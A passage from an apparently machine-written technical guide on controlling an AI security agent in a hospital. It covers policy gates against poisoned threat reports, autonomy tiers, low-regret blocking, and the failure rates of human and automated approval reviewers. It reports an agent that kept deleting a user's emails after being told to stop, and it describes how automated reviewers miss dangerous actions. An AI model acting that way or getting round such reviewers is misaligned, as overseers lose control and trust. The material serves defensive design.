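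The seventh rule, "Do not block untrusted IP", exposes a difficulty that is particular to security agents. In the notation of CaMeLoT, it is

AG(call_block_ip ⇒ ¬ip_tainted),

which means that on every path through the program, whenever the agent blocks an address, that address must not have come from an untrusted source. This sounds prudent, but it would stop the hospital from acting on its report. The address comes from the report, and nobody at the hospital could have supplied it beforehand.

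PACE would run into a similar problem, because it takes an agent's authority only from the user's authenticated request. An analyst who asks the agent to act on a report has not named an address, and if an alert starts the agent, the analyst has made no request. The hospital would have to grant authority through a standing rule covering addresses that the hospital does not know in advance.

Another of CaMeLoT's rules suggests a solution. It allows the agent to isolate a machine whose name came from the quarantined model, provided that a confirmation step comes first. The hospital can adopt the same idea for addresses:

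block(*a*) ⇒ confirmed(*a*),

where ordinary code marks address *a* as confirmed after checking it against records that outsiders cannot freely write. CaMeLoT itself tracks the order of calls and the origin of values, but not the values themselves. The gate therefore has to check, when the action runs, that the address it is about to block is the one it confirmed.

### Which records can confirm an address

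The firewall's record of outgoing connections is a good place to start. If a hospital machine has connected to the address, the report is at least relevant to the hospital. Incoming packets would be poor evidence because they can be forged, as they were in the attack on Tor.

A past connection is not enough, however, because hospital machines connect to the blood-test laboratory every day. The gate also needs to estimate how much the hospital relies on the address. It can count the machines that connected to the address in the previous 90 days and check whether any were servers. Heavy use over a long period suggests a service that the hospital needs.

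An attacker can manipulate these records to some extent by emailing staff a link to an address of his choice, since a few clicks would create outgoing connections. But this gains him little, because blocking an address that the hospital has only just started to contact does little harm. He cannot erase the laboratory's long history from the firewall's records, and the gate refuses to block the laboratory because of that history.

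These checks limit the damage if the report is wrong, but none of them proves that an address is malicious, which is a harder task.

The hospital can also restrict the values that the reading model may return. Costa and colleagues rank types of answer by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. An IPv4 address carries 32 bits, which is too little for a sentence of instructions but enough to name any of about 4.3 billion targets. If ordinary code first extracts the addresses in the report, the model only has to pick one by number, and a choice among eight addresses carries three bits. An attacker could still add the laboratory's address to the report, so the gate also needs the other checks.

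### The hospital's two proposals

The hospital now splits its agent into two models. The reader receives threat reports and has no tools. It can only output "block this address for 24 hours", identifying the address by its number in the extracted list and citing the report's identifier as evidence. The investigator searches the hospital's own records and may propose isolating workstations. It receives the addresses, domains and hashes from the report as separate values, but never the report's text. Its proposals go through the gate too, because it reads log entries that outsiders have written.

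The reader may add a note for the analysts. The gate ignores the note, and the hospital does not pass it to any other model, because the note could carry an instruction to that model in the way Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated.

The gate treats the two requests in the report as follows.

| Check | Block the listed address | Isolate the login server |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Passes, with one address and the fixed period of 24 hours | Fails, because the reader has no way to propose an isolation |
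| Target | Passes, because the address is external, 24 workstations have contacted it and no server has | Would fail, because the inventory lists a server |
| Protected list | Passes, because the address is not on it | Would fail, because the hospital has listed the login server |
| Rate limit | Passes, as the first of at most 20 blocks an hour | Not reached |
| Result | The firewall blocks the address and removes the block after 24 hours | The gate refuses and alerts an analyst |

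The hospital has set the limits for the target check at 50 workstations and no servers. A hospital server collects the blood-test laboratory's results, so the gate would stop a block on the laboratory even if somebody had forgotten to put it on the protected list.

The later checks on the login server matter if the first one fails. Suppose a log entry, which the investigator does read, contains the same request. The investigator can propose isolations, so its proposal would pass the schema check. The gate would then reject it because the target is a server.

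For a day, the block also prevents staff from reaching the ordinary websites that share the address. If the report had falsely listed the website of a small charity that two employees visit, the mistaken block would still have passed every check.

The gate also cannot check a proposal that the reader never makes. A hidden passage might cause the reader to classify the address as harmless and propose nothing. Ordinary code has already extracted every address from the report, so it can compare that list with the reader's proposals and send any address the reader left out to an analyst.

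## Sorting actions into tiers

The policy gate can check whether the agent may propose an action, but the hospital still has to decide which permitted actions run immediately and which wait for a person. It sorts actions into tiers, and all actions in a tier follow the same rule on evidence and approval. The same action can belong to different tiers on different machines. One rule per tool would be too crude because the harm from a mistake depends on the target.

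### The properties that set a tier

| Property | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can staff undo the action before its harm spreads? | They can reconnect a workstation in minutes, but they cannot recall an email |
| Blast radius | How much could a wrong action damage before someone stops or undoes it? | Blocking a domain affects one site, while blocking a shared address may affect thousands |
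| Speed of harm | How soon would a wrong action hurt somebody? | Losing the medication server delays treatment within minutes, while losing an archive may not matter until Monday |
| Effect outside the team | Who bears the cost, and can they correct the mistake? | Patients and suppliers cannot see why the agent acted |
| Loss of evidence | Does the action destroy something investigators need? | Restarting a machine wipes its memory |

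An action can score well on one property and badly on another. Killing a suspicious program on one desktop computer has a small blast radius, but it destroys the program's memory, which may hold the only record of the attacker's commands. Isolating the computer is more inconvenient for its user but leaves the memory intact. An average score would hide such differences, so the hospital assigns each action to a tier based on its worst property.

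The hospital deliberately doesn't use the model's stated confidence to sort actions into tiers. That confidence is an estimate of *p*, the chance that a machine is compromised, whereas a tier depends mainly on what happens if the agent is wrong. Disconnecting the medication server by mistake does the same harm whether the stated confidence was 60% or 95%. Attackers also write part of what the model reads, so they can raise its confidence. And unless somebody has checked the model's past estimates against what turned out to be true, a stated confidence of 95% may not mean that it is right 95% of the time. The gate should require specific records instead.

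Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, take a different approach and calculate autonomy from a formula. It uses scores between 0 and 1:

autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust),

trust = α₁ × explainability + α₂ × past performance + α₃ × (1 − uncertainty).

The λ and α terms are weights, and the α weights add up to 1. If a task has the maximum risk and complexity scores of 1, and both λ weights are 0.5, autonomy equals trust. If explainability and past performance are also both 0.6 and the α weights are equal, an uncertainty of 0.9 gives an autonomy of 0.43. On the framework's scale, the system would then need approval before critical actions. If uncertainty falls to 0, autonomy rises to 0.73, and the system may act alone.

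If the uncertainty score came from the model itself, a persuasive report could remove the approval step from the hospital's most dangerous task. Mohsin and colleagues demonstrated their framework in a simulated cyberattack on a port, but their assistant worked at one fixed level and needed approval for major actions, so the exercise gives little evidence of how well the formula would choose between levels.

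### Levels of autonomy

Researchers divided automation into levels long before security agents existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. The paper also gives a ten-point scale for decisions and actions. Mohsin and colleagues use five levels, adapted from those for self-driving cars. The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

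| What the machine does | Parasuraman and colleagues | Mohsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because a person does all the work | 1 | Level 0 |
| Offers options or a recommendation | 2 to 4 | Level 1 |
| Acts after a person approves | 5 | Level 2 |
| Acts unless a person objects within a set time | 6 | No separate level |
| Acts, then informs a person | 7 | Level 3 |
| Acts, and informs a person only on request, by its own choice or never | 8 to 10 | Level 4 |

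The last two matches are approximate, because Level 3 also includes escalating unusual cases and Level 4 includes periodic audits, which a machine at point 10 would ignore.

A hospital that adopts either scale should write down exactly when a person has to act, because the usual labels are ambiguous. Mohsin and colleagues label Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop" but describe analysts who supervise "on the loop" and step in only for exceptions. Two engineers could read a policy based on that definition and configure the gate differently.

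The four functions explain why one agent can search freely and still need permission to act. But they do not distinguish isolating a workstation from purging an email, because both count as carrying out an action.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

The Security Autonomy Matrix, a 2026 framework, sorts actions into five classes. Its table has one row for each workflow, such as responding to a detection on a workstation, and each class of action in the row has its own autonomy level. The row also lists an accountable person, the point where someone can approve or reverse an action, the remaining risk, and the conditions for reopening the decision.

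| Class | What it covers | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Querying data | Searching login records |
| Write | A change the agent can reverse in the same system without a saved copy | Isolating a workstation |
| Send | Communicating with anyone outside the team that runs the agent | Emailing the blood-test laboratory |
| Spend | Committing money, credits or quota | Using up the daily allowance of a paid lookup service |
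| Delete | Removing something, or destroying a state that only a saved copy or a rebuild can restore | Purging a message from every mailbox |

The five levels closely match those of Mohsin and colleagues. At the "manual" level the AI isn't involved, and at the "advisory" level it only recommends actions. A "supervised" agent needs approval for each action, a "conditional" agent acts within set limits, and an "independent" agent acts alone and is audited later.

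To tell a write from a delete, the hospital lists every change the action makes in the target system. The action is a write if the agent can undo all of those changes within that system, using the authority it already has. Otherwise, it is a delete.

Isolating a machine is a write because the EDR product can reconnect it directly. Killing a process is a delete because restarting the program doesn't restore what was in its memory. Quarantining a file is also a delete because restoring it depends on a copy that the product keeps for a limited number of days.

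Under the framework, a backup does not change an action's class. Otherwise, a team could relabel any dangerous action as safe by adding a recovery feature, and the label would be wrong if the feature failed. A backup is still a reason to allow more autonomy, so an agent that moves phishing emails to a recoverable folder needs less supervision than one that erases them.

Granting someone a permission counts as a write because the agent can withdraw it, although withdrawing it does not undo what the person did in the meantime. A script belongs to every class its effects fall into. When an action falls into two classes, the stricter level applies. For example, an agent that may disable accounts without approval but needs approval to send email also needs approval for a command that does both.

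An action's class does not show its blast radius, so the framework also accounts for blast radius and whether staff can undo a mistake faster than the damage spreads. For example, isolating the medication server is a write and quarantining one file on an office computer is a delete, but the isolation could do far more harm. In the framework's sample row for isolation, an analyst approves every case, and a more senior responder must approve isolating any server or any group of more than five workstations.

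The hospital does not let the agent reconnect machines, because it could follow a hidden instruction to reconnect an infected one. Under a strict reading of the test, isolating a machine would then count as a delete, even though the help desk can reverse it in minutes. The hospital instead asks whether anyone on duty can undo the action quickly.

For agents that read untrusted text, the framework recommends requiring approval for every class of action where a mistake could do serious harm or be hard to reverse. If a hospital allows more autonomy than that, it should tighten the limits on what the agent can affect, as the hospital does for ordinary workstations.

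### Low-regret response

Security teams faced the same decision before language models could read a threat report. *Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD)*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a framework for connecting and automating security products. Watson and Hancock (2018) argue in *Low-Regret Response Actions*, part of the IACD work, that organisations already let antivirus vendors act automatically on their machines. They consider it more useful to ask when an action is safe to automate than which action is.

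They compare the benefit of an action with the regret it might cause.

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Already common, as when antivirus software removes known malware | Keep human oversight, and protect the system in the meantime |
| Low benefit | The best place to add automation | Find out what information would move the case to another box |

*Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) calls an automated action low-regret if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations, whether or not the intelligence is correct. In the hospital's formula, *C*, the harm from a wrong action, is then close to zero, and so is the threshold *C* / (*C* + *D*). With *D* = 19 and *C* = 0.01, acting is worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real is more than about 1 in 1,900.

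Frick describes how to apply this to a list of indicators. Software first removes likely false positives and anything that existing tools already block. If an indicator is on the allow list of resources the organisation uses, the software sends it to an analyst. It then checks whether any user or tool in the organisation has ever accessed the address, site or file. If none has, the software can block it without waiting for proof that it is malicious. The software should make each block easy to undo, in case somebody needs the resource later.

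In pilot work, APL found that up to 99% of indicators passed the check for past use after it excluded false positives. In other pilots, with operators of critical infrastructure, only about a third of all incoming intelligence qualified as low-regret. The lower figure covers all incoming intelligence and uses general checks that a sharing organisation can apply for its members, while the higher figure is a best case for a check of one organisation's own records.

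*Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage* (Frick, 2021) lists some of these general checks. A newly registered domain is unlikely to be essential to anyone, and an address that has hosted only one or two domains is safer to block than a busy one. But the list also includes indicators that analysts consider very likely to be malicious, which is evidence about *p*, not *C*. GitHub once appeared on a feed, and attackers sometimes use such sites, but blocking it could disrupt a hospital's software teams.

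Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that response time fell from about three days to under three minutes in a year-long trial across four US states. One state blocked 270,000 attacks from a single source on the day the source first appeared. In earlier work, Johns Hopkins APL reported that response time fell from 11 hours to 10 minutes, and to as little as one second for some pre-approved responses.

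These accounts come from the laboratory that designed the method. They do not include a count of wrong blocks, and the 270,000 "attacks" could be repeated attempts by a few machines. The method is also a few years old, and CISA's *Applying Low Regret Methodology for Response to Indicators White Paper* now carries a notice that archived material may be outdated. But the method's reasoning does not depend on the technology, and it gives the hospital a good rule for preventive blocks.

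The check for past use helps less during an attack. The criminals' address fails the check because 24 workstations have contacted it, which is also why the hospital wants to block the address. The hospital therefore needs another rule for addresses that its machines have used only a little.

### Where products put the boundary

Commercial products increasingly leave this choice to the customer. SentinelOne, which sells endpoint security, offers an AI investigator called Purple AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that customers could set it to trigger automated responses or only to suggest next steps. In August, SentinelOne announced that its AI could investigate an alert, reach a verdict and carry out the response within boundaries the customer sets.

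SentinelOne says that security teams choose where the AI acts alone and where it stops for approval, and that they can trace and override every action. Customers can also build and validate blocks of response steps for the AI to call, much like the closed list of actions that Koutidis and colleagues used. At the time of the announcement, the company expected the new workflow features to become generally available later that quarter.

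Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* reports the company's claim of more than 8,500 critical investigations a day. That figure indicates how much the product is used, but not how many customers allow containment without approval or how often the AI isolates the wrong machine.

*Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), from OpenAI, which sells models and agents, is more restrictive. It recommends limiting automated response to well-bounded containment actions that the organisation has approved in advance, and having people handle serious or ambiguous incidents. This is general guidance rather than a setting in a security product, but it would give a hospital a sensible starting point for configuring SentinelOne's control.

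### Limits on the total effect

A hospital that judges each action separately can still lose control of their combined effect. OpenAI uses three terms for what an agent could do. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can access, change or contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible when the organisation's controls are working. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can cause before it needs another independent decision.

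An agent might read customer records and draft a reply that a person must approve. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the records and might leak them another way. In the hospital, the gate checks each firewall block but lets through every block within the limits. The hospital therefore has to work out what the agent could still do if all its proposals were wrong.

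Its current policy allows 20 blocks an hour, each lasting 24 hours. The number in force at once could therefore reach

20 × 24 = 480.

That is many more than the hourly figure suggests, so the hospital also caps the blocks in force at 100 across all investigations. If each investigation had its own limit, ten of them could do ten times the damage. The hospital also limits isolations to three in any one department, because isolating ten workstations could close the emergency department if they were all there, but would only be a nuisance if they were spread across the hospital.

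An attacker could also exploit a cap by filling a feed with 100 harmless addresses to use up the allowance just before an attack. The gate should therefore pass proposals beyond the cap to a person instead of discarding them.

Automatic expiry limits how long a mistake lasts. It suits firewall blocks, because IP addresses get reassigned, but not isolation, because a timer that reconnected an infected workstation at 3 a.m. would let the attacker back in. The hospital therefore sets its isolation timer to call an analyst instead.

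### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its software on Windows computers a faulty update that made Windows crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the update was meant to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows devices, and reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. Many machines restarted and crashed repeatedly. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days after the update.

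No AI agent was involved, but an agent that applies one wrong conclusion to every machine would create the same problem. Suppose the hospital's agent wants to quarantine a file on all 4,000 workstations, and each quarantine has a 1% chance of disabling the machine. On average, 40 machines would be disabled. If the failures are independent, the number will nearly always be between 20 and 60. But if they share one cause, such as a hash that belongs to a Windows component, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 4,000 do.

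The average is the same in both cases, but the shared failure is far worse. A nurse can switch to another computer when one on the ward fails, but not when they all do. IT staff who could repair 40 machines in a day may also need weeks to repair 4,000. Multiplying the harm from one failure by the number of machines therefore underestimates the total harm of a shared failure.

A staged rollout makes a change on a few machines first and continues only if they still work. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists extra deployment stages and acceptance checks among the company's remedies. The hospital could quarantine the file on five workstations in the IT department, wait an hour and then continue.

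The hour's wait in staging gives real malware more time to run, so staging suits preventive changes better than urgent containment. Staging also reveals only faults that appear during the wait. A crash is obvious within minutes, but a faulty detection rule that never raises an alert looks the same as a working rule with nothing to detect.

### Actions that look harmless

Closing an alert is among the agent's most dangerous actions, even though it leaves every computer running. An analyst can reopen the alert with one click but has no reason to, so any intruder behind it can keep working. Wilson warned about this kind of silent closure. The hospital therefore lets its agent recommend closing alerts but not close them. The agent may still attach exact duplicates to an open alert, which saves analysts some work and keeps the case visible.

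An exception tells a security tool to ignore a particular file, folder or address. It usually covers every machine and all future events, so it has a larger blast radius than isolating one computer. A poisoned report could describe the criminals' program as a legitimate repair tool and recommend an exception for it. Nothing would stop working, so no user would complain. The hospital leaves exceptions entirely to its engineers.

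Writing a detection rule can also do harm, even though it sounds like observation, as gathering telemetry did in CrowdStrike's case. A rule that matches too much can produce more alerts than analysts can handle, and if the hospital has linked alerts to automatic responses, it can also isolate machines. The agent may draft a rule and test it on old logs, but an engineer has to approve it, and at first the rule may only raise alerts.

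Sharing a report with other organisations cannot be undone. It may reveal private information, break the restrictions on the original report, or spread mistakes. In the sharing scheme that Frick describes, indicators include the results of earlier checks so that recipients don't have to repeat them. This saves time, but if the hospital wrongly listed a medical supplier's address, many other hospitals might block the supplier within minutes. Outside lookups need similar care because they can reveal an investigation.

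### The hospital's tiers

The hospital adds these rules to the agent's grant. The gate still refuses any action that has no rule, and it checks a report's sharing marks before allowing a block.

| Tier | Action | Limit | Evidence required | Who approves | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs freely | Search logs, endpoints and inventory | Read only, with patients' names masked | An open case | Nobody | Nothing to undo, though a leak is permanent |
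| Runs freely | Attach a duplicate alert | The original alert stays open | Ordinary code finds that all relevant fields match | Nobody | Separate the alerts |
| Acts, then reports | Read one mailbox | One hour, messages from the last two days | EDR record linking its owner to the case | Nobody | Access ends, but staff cannot undo the reading |
| Acts, then reports | Block an address or domain that no hospital machine has contacted in 90 days | 20 blocks an hour, 100 in force, 24 hours each, nothing on the protected list | A current report or feed entry | Nobody | Lift the block or let it expire |
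| Acts, then reports | Block an address or domain that at most 50 workstations and no servers have contacted | The same limits, shared with the row above | A current report and the hospital's own record of an outgoing connection | Nobody | Lift the block or let it expire |
| Acts, then reports | Isolate an ordinary workstation | Ten at once, three per department | EDR record from that workstation of suspicious program behaviour | Nobody | The help desk reconnects it after an analyst's check |
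| Waits for approval | Isolate workstations beyond those limits, or on a log match alone | Only the machines named in the request | Log match for each machine | Analyst on duty | The help desk reconnects them |
| Waits for approval | Quarantine a file | Five workstations, then the rest after an hour | Hash match, and no match in a catalogue of known software | Analyst on duty | Restore the saved copy before it expires |
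| Waits for approval | Kill a process | One process, after saving its memory | EDR record of what the process did | Analyst on duty | Restart the program |
| Waits for approval | Disable an account | One account | Login records that suggest a stolen password | Analyst on duty, and the ward manager for a clinician | Enable the account |
| Waits for approval | Deploy a detection rule | Alerts only, on 50 workstations for the first day | Test on 90 days of logs | Detection engineer | Remove the rule |
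| Waits for approval | Share a report outside | Named recipients | A source for every claim | Head of the SOC | Send a correction |
| People only | Isolate a server or medical equipment, or shut down remote access | The agent may only recommend it | Staff decide | On-call engineer and clinical manager | The engineer restores the connection |
| People only | Close an alert, add an exception or reconnect a machine | The agent may only recommend it | Staff decide | Analyst for alerts and reconnections, engineer for exceptions | Reopen the alert, remove the exception or isolate the machine again |

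Once the firewall has blocked the criminals' address, the agent checks the 24 workstations that contacted that address for endpoint evidence. With the earlier invented figures, it should find that a word processor started the suspicious program on about two of the four infected workstations and probably on none of the 20 clean ones. The agent isolates those two, including WS-0417, and reports what it did.

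About two of the other 22 workstations are infected, so each has roughly a 9% chance of infection. That exceeds the 5% threshold for a single office workstation, but the threshold did not account for losing 22 at once. The agent therefore sends an analyst one request listing the machines by department. Until the analyst responds, the firewall block keeps all 22 from reaching the criminals' known server, which reduces the damage unless the criminals have another.

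## Human approval and its limits

An analyst must approve the agent's request to isolate 22 more workstations before it can act. The hospital can also let people stop the agent partway through its work or check its actions afterwards. These forms of oversight prevent different harms.

### Before, during and after an action

| Harm | Approval before | Power to interrupt | Review after |
|---|---|---|---|
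| The agent isolates a clean workstation | Prevents it if the analyst spots the mistake | Little use, because isolation takes seconds | Shortens the outage |
| A faulty quarantine spreads to 4,000 workstations | Prevents it only if the request reveals the fault | Limits it to the first few machines | Restores the files |
| The agent sends private mail outside | Prevents it if the analyst notices the recipient | May stop a long transfer | Cannot recall the mail, but can close the route |
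| The agent wrongly judges an alert harmless | No effect, because there is no proposal to approve | No effect, because nothing visible happens | Finds the mistake if somebody rechecks the alert |

Approval covers only what the agent proposes, so the hospital needs later review even if a person approves every change. Aaron Bugal of Sophos, which sells security services, told PCQuest that reviewing completed investigations matters most in the first 90 to 180 days. He also wants people to be able to interrupt or redirect any automated response that could affect essential systems.

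The mechanism for interrupting an agent has to work outside the language model, because the model may ignore an instruction to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. The hospital's analysts can instead stop the agent by cancelling its session token at the policy gate, which makes every further call fail.

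### What an approval request should contain

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. An approval request should answer those questions so that the analyst doesn't have to search. The hospital's gate sends the following request for the 22 workstations:

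| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action and targets | Isolate 22 named workstations, listed by department |
| Evidence and its origin | The firewall recorded each machine contacting the address in the report. EDR has no record of suspicious programs on any of them. |
| Likely result | Cuts off about two infected machines and 20 clean ones |
| Expected disruption | Eight machines are on wards and 14 in offices. None controls medical equipment. |
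| Way to undo it | The help desk reconnects each machine in minutes, after an analyst's check |
| Deadline | 03:00, and what the gate will do if nobody answers |

Ordinary code fills in these fields from the action record, which is the proposal the gate has checked, the inventory and the logs. The model's summary would be a poor source because hostile text may have shaped it, as it did in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments. If the model also wrote the approval request, the attacker would influence both the action and the argument for it.

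The gate either labels or omits any text in the record that an outsider wrote. The analyst's approval applies only to the 22 machines shown, so the agent needs a new request to add another.

Analysts also seem to prefer evidence they can trace to its source. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an agent for a university's SOC and observed how analysts used it on real alerts. The agent could only read data and draft reports. At first it described its lookups in text. The text was correct, but analysts used the agent on just three tickets in more than four weeks, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand.

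The researchers then made the lookup tools capture a screenshot of each result. Analysts used the agent on 105 tickets over the next two months and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those tickets. A model that produces only text could not have invented the images. But a screenshot proves only what a service displayed, so a screenshot of poisoned intelligence would look as genuine as any other.

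The model's explanation can still help if people see the facts first. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 24 people judged simulated alerts with different kinds of AI explanation. They were right 71% of the time with a short written rationale and 82% with a confidence bar that they could expand to read the reasoning. Novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically. Only half the participants were working analysts, and Rajhans calls the study's advice preliminary. The hospital puts the model's explanation behind a button, below the facts from the record.

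### Evidence from programmers

A good approval request helps only if the reviewer reads it. Approval fatigue is the tendency to check requests less carefully as they accumulate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself prove carelessness.

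An experiment in the later article provides more direct evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative to these prompts, and the testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk.

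Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure its quality.

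### Evidence from security analysts

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's own product with 167 professional analysts. Each judged 25 emails that users had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group worked without AI. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue, labeling one harmless email "malicious" and one malicious email "not malicious."

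| Planted mistake | Analysts with the agent who got it wrong | Control group who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email, "malicious" verdict | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious email, "not malicious" verdict | 46% | 17% |

The small difference in the first row could be due to chance, and Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. But about half of each group judged the harmless email malicious, so even without automation bias, an analyst's approval may be a weak check against mistaken isolation.

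The second row matters more to a hospital that fears suppressed alerts. Analysts who saw a false reassurance missed the attack far more often. Their trust was partly reasonable, since Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent considers harmless, and Microsoft's product already closes those cases. This saves a lot of work when the agent's mistakes are accidental, but an attacker who could influence the verdict would face no human check. The hospital instead gives analysts a daily sample of alerts that the agent recommends closing. It hides the agent's verdict because the control group did much better without seeing one.

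Experienced analysts do not accept everything an agent writes. In Banstola and colleagues' study, they reused at least some of the agent's text in 98 of 108 reports but deleted its recommended action in 34. Much of the disagreement came from the analysts' local knowledge. Fifteen of the alerts that the agent marked uncertain involved a type of connection that students at the university often set up, so analysts closed them as harmless. Nobody independently checked whether the analysts were right, and three people handled 100 of the tickets.

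### What may not transfer

The figures from programmers could overstate the problem in a SOC. Each prompt interrupts a programmer who wants the agent to finish the job, whereas checking proposals is part of an analyst's work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak automation bias or none in studies where experts did tasks that matched their jobs. Training may also matter. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

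In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples (about 7%). Time pressure did not change that rate, but it made the errors larger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If approving an isolation takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, tired analysts will probably approve too many isolations. The hospital makes approving and rejecting equally easy.

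### Automated reviewers

Auto mode, Anthropic's alternative to prompts, uses a second language model to allow or block actions on the user's behalf. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still starts with manual approval.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes the tool results, which may contain hostile text. Without those results, if the agent tries to cancel a job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the job's number came from a search or the agent made it up. The hospital's gate can check such details with ordinary code.

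Review happens in two stages. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders only the actions the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

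*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted, and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not applicable |
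| Anthropic: one dangerous command for each of the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not applicable |
| Ji, Li and colleagues: 253 actions with ambiguous limits | 81.0% | Not reported |
| Ji, Li and colleagues: the 160 of those that reached the reviewer | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Ji, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and do not see their result as a contradiction. They also found that an agent can sometimes achieve the same effect through actions the reviewer does not check. Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since their test in April, and in trials with the safety company Apollo Research, the reviewer's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 81% may therefore be out of date.

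Anthropic's own account describes the same weakness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, does not authorise every deletion. Security requests are often just as vague, as when an analyst tells the agent to contain an infection without saying how many machines it may disconnect.

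Sending doubtful actions to a person does not reliably stop them either. In one version of Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer flagged all seven actions that went beyond the user's request, but participants still approved 46% of them. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The hospital lets an automated reviewer block a proposal or add a warning, but does not accept the reviewer's approval in place of an analyst's.

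### Eight hours of approvals

Suppose the agent sends analysts 120 proposals a day, and each takes four minutes to check:

120 × 4 = 480 minutes, or 8 hours.

If an agent makes 120 proposals a day and each takes four minutes to check, reviewing them fills one analyst's eight-hour shift, with no time for breaks or other work. Proposals also arrive in bursts during an attack. If 30 arrive over an hour, checking them takes two hours, and the last waits about an hour for an answer. Spending one minute on each would cut the daily load to two hours but leave the analyst little time to look at the evidence.

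The hospital could group proposals that rest on the same evidence. It could also have analysts approve a plan that lets the agent take certain actions later if stated conditions hold. The figures for these two methods are invented.

| Method | Daily load | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 120 separately | 8 hours | Fatigue and long queues |
| Check 20 groups of six, at 10 minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | One mistake affects six targets at once |
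| Approve six plans that cover 90 proposals, at 15 minutes each, and check the other 30 separately | 3 hours 30 minutes | The agent acts on evidence that no person has seen |

Grouping proposals works best when one fact decides all of them. The 22 workstations can be grouped because all of them contacted the same address and there is no further evidence against any of them. An unrelated server added to the list would be easy to overlook. The gate therefore groups only proposals with the same action and type of evidence, lists unusual targets first, and lets the analyst remove machines one by one.

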